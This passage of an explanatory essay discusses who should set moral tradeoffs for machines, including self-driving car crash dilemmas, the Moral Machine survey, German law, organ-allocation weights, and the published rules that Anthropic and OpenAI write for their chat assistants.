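A law could require every car to minimise deaths, but participants tended not to support that either. Even when a car could save ten people by sacrificing its passenger, average support for making the sacrifice compulsory was below the middle of the scale. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

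Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a compulsory rule could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose a country has 3,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars would reduce them to 300, and a rule about sacrificing passengers would save ten more lives a year. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, 2,700 more people would die, and the rule would take 270 years to save that many. The argument depends on people actually refusing to buy the cars, but the participants were paid 25 cents to imagine a product that hardly anyone had used, and the researchers warn that such attitudes may change.

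### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the largest attempt to find out what the public wants from these cars. Visitors saw accidents in which a car had to kill one group or another and chose which, making about 40 million decisions in total. According to Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed*, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included many in Asia.

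Edmond Awad, one of the researchers, said the original purpose was only to describe what people prefer. But *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used answers from 1.3 million visitors to design a program that would make the choice. The program uses each person's answers, about fourteen on average, to estimate how much weight that person gives to features such as age. It then combines everyone's weights into a single model, which can pick an option almost instantly.

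Combining voters' weights can produce a policy that nobody supports. Suppose half the voters count a passenger the same as one pedestrian, and the other half count a passenger the same as nine. A car that used the average, five, would sacrifice four pedestrians to save its passenger, which the first half would oppose. It would also sacrifice its passenger to save six pedestrians, which the second half would oppose.

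*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes the more basic objection that testing a car's program against the survey substitutes survey data for moral facts, and can show only whether the program agrees with the average respondent. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a similar criticism and adds that the website ignored racial and ethnic bias. Because such bias is widespread, leaving it out makes the website a poor description of people's preferences. If the researchers left race out because a car should not act on racist preferences, they had already judged one preference by a moral standard, and would need to judge the preference for the young in the same way before putting it in a car.

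Thoma has more practical doubts. The dilemmas are extreme and leave out uncertainty, whereas a real car can only estimate what other road users will do. People's judgements about situations they have never considered may also be unreliable. And each question concerns a single car, so the answers don't show what policy people would want for all cars. A government could still use the survey to predict which rules would cause outrage, but it may sometimes have to adopt an unpopular rule.

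### A setting for the owner

If people disagree, perhaps each owner should decide. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a car with a knob that its passenger can turn to "altruist", "impartial" or "egoist". On "altruist" the car always sacrifices its passenger to save others, on "impartial" it minimises deaths, and on "egoist" it always sacrifices others to save its passenger.

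The knob could also have settings in between. At 0.6, the passenger's life has a weight of 0.6 and another person's has a weight of 0.4, which is the same as giving the passenger a multiplier of 1.5. Suppose swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. The car compares

- swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- going straight: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

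and swerves, because 0.30 is the smaller expected loss. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 per cent, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight. An impartial car would still swerve.

Part of the case for the knob is legal. In many countries, a driver who kills someone to save her own life can avoid punishment by pleading necessity. A programmer is in no danger, so he may not have this defence, especially if the program kills several people to save one. Contissa and colleagues think an owner who chose the setting might have the defence, because her own life would be at stake. She could still have to pay compensation, and insurers would probably charge more for a selfish setting.

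The higher premium would make selfish owners bear some of the cost, but it wouldn't give pedestrians any say. A selfish setting also allows more than a prerogative to decline a sacrifice would. If Ruth stays at home, she fails to save people, whereas a car on the "egoist" setting might swerve into a passer-by who was in no danger. As Kagan argued, a permission to protect oneself needs a separate duty not to harm others, and the knob doesn't include one.

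### A compulsory common setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that owners would be better off without the choice. Pan's *Autonomous cars* (2022), which presents their argument, gives an example with two cars, one carrying two people and the other carrying one. In a version where everyone in one of the cars must die, cars that minimise deaths sacrifice the person travelling alone. If both cars protect their own passengers, chance decides which car is lost, and an average of 1.5 people die instead of one.

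Suppose one of the three is Johanna, who is equally likely to be any of them. Her setting controls whichever car she is in, and chance decides whenever the two cars have conflicting aims. Her risk of dying is then:

| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects their own car |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects her own car | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If only Johanna has the selfish setting, for example, she is safe whenever she shares a car. She travels alone a third of the time and has a one in two chance of dying when she does, so her overall risk is one in six.

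Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever others do, and so is everyone else. But if they all choose it, each has a risk of one half instead of one third. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require every car to minimise harm to all the people affected.

The argument works for people who are equally likely to be in either position. In this example, someone who always drives alone has a one-half chance of dying if all the cars are selfish, but is certain to die if they all minimise deaths. For someone who always travels with a companion, the same change cuts the risk from one half to zero. The compulsory rule reduces total deaths, but its supporters need another argument to justify it to the lone driver.

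In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović argues that cars should have no rules for choosing one human life over another. He objects that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the owner's survival, and that a compulsory one lets the state use people in the same way. He adds that a vote could not make the compulsory rule right, because majorities can be wrong. He also thinks people might come to fear a system that could sacrifice them at any time, much as they would avoid a hospital that killed healthy visitors for their organs.

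### What Germany allows

Bracanović's position is partly based on the 2017 report of an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister. The commission gave human life priority over animals and property, and said that in an unavoidable accident a car must not distinguish between people by features such as age or sex. This rule conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine survey. The commission also ruled out sacrificing one person to save several others, and warned that the state would be acting in a "very paternalistic manner" if it prescribed the correct choice in such dilemmas.

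Yet the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. A rule that lowers every road user's risk before anyone knows who will be hit is different from picking out a victim. The distinction is harder to apply to the lone driver, because a rule that always protects the fuller car does not lower his risk. The commission also said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which would count against the "egoist" setting.

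Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered fully autonomous vehicles since July 2021. Section 1e requires them to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The Act has no rule on whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting three, so it doesn't settle Gogoll and Müller's central dispute with their critics.

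A car without settings for dilemmas would still distribute risk. When it passes a cyclist on a narrow road, moving over makes the cyclist safer but brings the passenger closer to oncoming traffic. Wang explains that a car's planning software normally chooses a path by adding up weighted scores for aims such as safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible way to decide who should bear the risk. These everyday choices of path probably matter more than the rare dilemmas because cars make them constantly, but they have received much less public attention.

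### What a simulation can decide about organs

Public bodies have more experience setting such weights for organ transplants. When a liver becomes available, they must decide how far it may travel. Sending it further can help the sickest patients and reduce differences between regions, but the organ deteriorates on the way.

One possible rule for allocating donor livers ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. In an invented example, Ana has an urgency score of 35 and is 800 miles from the donor, while Ben has a score of 28 and is 50 miles away. If the rule subtracts half a point for every 100 miles, Ana gets the liver with 31 points to Ben's 27.75. If it subtracts one and a half points, Ben gets it with 27.25 points to Ana's 23. A computer can apply either penalty, but someone has to choose which one it uses.

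Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of such policies. For each one they estimated total deaths, differences in access between regions, the distance organs travelled, and how transplants were spread between more and less severely ill patients. Suppose a simulation like theirs compared three policies:

| Policy | Deaths a year | Gap in access between the best- and worst-served regions |
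|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 12 percentage points |
| B | 1,020 | 5 percentage points |
| C | 1,030 | 8 percentage points |

Policy B is better than C in both respects, so the simulation gives a good reason to drop C. It can't show whether B is better than A, because that depends on whether a fairer distribution is worth twenty lives a year. Bertsimas and colleagues left such choices to policy makers. The estimates might also be wrong, because they come from past records, and doctors may accept different organs once the rules change.

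### Learning the weights from the public

The organisation that runs the American transplant system tried to involve the public when it designed a new points system for allocating lungs, which took effect in March 2023. It asked patients, doctors and other members of the public to compare the system's aims in pairs and say how much more important one was than the other. If there were only two aims, for example, someone who thought urgency was three times as important as distance would give them weights of 75 and 25 per cent. A committee considered the answers, had possible weights tested in simulations, and invited public comments on its proposal.

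The system it introduced gave each patient up to 100 points. Up to 25 were for the risk of dying without a transplant and up to 25 for the chance of surviving long after one. Children could get 20. Another 15 were for patients whose blood type, height or immune system made a match hard to find, 5 for people who had once donated an organ, and 10 for patients whose transplant would be easier to arrange.

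Participants can easily compare aims in pairs, but their answers can be misleading. The importance of distance depends on whether the choice is between 50 and 100 miles or between 50 and 2,000, and a question about "distance" in general doesn't specify the range. Asking people to choose between outcomes like those of policies A and B, with the number of deaths shown, would be more informative.

Another approach limits the influence of the public's weights. In 2020 Rachel Freedman and colleagues used survey answers in a program for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Researchers later used some of the same answers to test language models. The program first found the largest number of transplants that could be arranged, then used the public's views about age, drinking and health only to choose between plans that achieved that number. The public's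 preferences therefore never reduced the total number of transplants, though they could still decide who missed out.

### The rules that companies write for chat assistants

Chat assistants can affect far more people than a transplant system can, and their developers write most of the rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published the current version of its constitution, a document about how its Claude models should think and behave. OpenAI published its Model Spec, a similar document for its models, in 2024 and has revised it several times.

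Anthropic and OpenAI both want their assistants to respect users' decisions about their own lives. Anthropic says Claude may express concern when someone wants to do something legal that endangers only herself, but should generally respect her choice. It also counts unrequested lecturing or moralising as a fault. OpenAI likewise discourages preachy answers, and says an assistant may voice disagreement but should respect the user's final decision. Neither company tells its assistant what multiplier Ruth should use. An assistant that followed either company's guidelines would help her think about going abroad, and might give an opinion if she asked, but it wouldn't press her to go.

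Both documents are stricter about harm to others. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether they have consented. It also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. OpenAI has similar prohibitions. Users can change many of an assistant's habits, such as its tone, but not these rules. In effect, the companies have combined an owner's setting with a compulsory one, which applies roughly where other people would be harmed.

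Anthropic also tells Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message, and to ask which response would be best overall. This is close to what Thoma calls acting for a high-level agent. Suppose a thousand people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. If nearly all of them want to stay safe and the rest could easily find the answer elsewhere, the assistant should answer. For a request that could help someone kill thousands, one dangerous user in a million might be reason enough to refuse. The other 999,999 then lose some help through no fault of their own, and each could fairly say that the refusal makes no sense in her case.

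### Who wrote these rules?

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, was the main author of its constitution. Other employees wrote parts of it, and the company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec, and the company invites public feedback. Nobody outside either company has a vote on the final text.

Both companies have tried giving the public a larger role. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chat assistant. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting document matched Anthropic's own constitution at the time. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version and later added a principle about disability rights from the project to Claude 3's constitution. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the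 world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. It compared their rankings with the Model Spec and changed some passages where the two differed.

These projects gave people some influence but no authority. The companies chose the participants and the questions and decided which results to use. A thousand people is enough for an opinion poll, but most participants had little time to learn about the subject or hear from people who disagreed with them.

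Anthropic's constitution gives the company the final say in disagreements about safety. It justifies this by saying that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not by claiming that Anthropic is especially wise. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have some rules, since it will have to answer for what its models do. It is a weaker reason for the company to write those rules itself, because the law also makes car manufacturers responsible for their brakes without letting them write the safety standards.

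### Comparing the claims to decide

| Who sets the tradeoff | Main claim to decide | Who bears the cost | How people can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The choice may concern their own lives | The user, or strangers if the machine can harm them | Users can change the setting, but strangers can't |
| Companies | They build the system and are legally responsible for it | Mostly users and strangers | Customers can leave, and others can complain or sue |
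| Legislatures | Voters elected them | Everyone the law covers, sometimes mainly a minority | Elections, courts and public debate |
| Public panels | Their members represent the public or the people affected | Mostly people outside the panel | Little, unless a public body has to respond |

Users have the strongest claim to set the tradeoff when they alone will bear the loss, as Omar does with his donation. He has a much weaker claim to set it for his car, because his choice may harm a cyclist he never meets.

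Companies know most about how their systems work and can correct a mistake within days. They can remove a safeguard just as quickly, and they have a commercial reason to favour customers over strangers. Buyers who dislike a company's rules can choose another product, but pedestrians can't choose which company's cars they encounter.

Legislatures can bind both companies and users, and anyone who loses under a law can try to get it changed. They are better placed than the others to settle questions like the choice between policies A and B, because that choice imposes losses on people without their agreement. But elections protect small groups poorly. Patients waiting for livers are too few to decide an election, and a person who always drives alone may have little chance of outvoting families. A national legislature also answers only to its own voters, while a chat assistant may give the same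 advice in a hundred countries.

A panel can hear from patients, drivers and doctors who would otherwise have little influence, and its members can spend weeks on a question that most voters will never think about. If organisers choose members by lot, no party or company picks them. The members still have no more right than anyone else to impose a loss on a stranger. Their proposals carry more weight if an elected body must accept them or explain publicly why it won't, because that body then has to answer for the result.

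People can contest a tradeoff only if they know about it. American lung patients can look up how many points the system for allocating donor lungs gives to each aim, and argue that 10 for ease of transport is too many. Makers of self-driving cars generally keep secret the weights their planning software uses, so a cyclist can't find out how much the passenger's comfort counted when a car passed too close.
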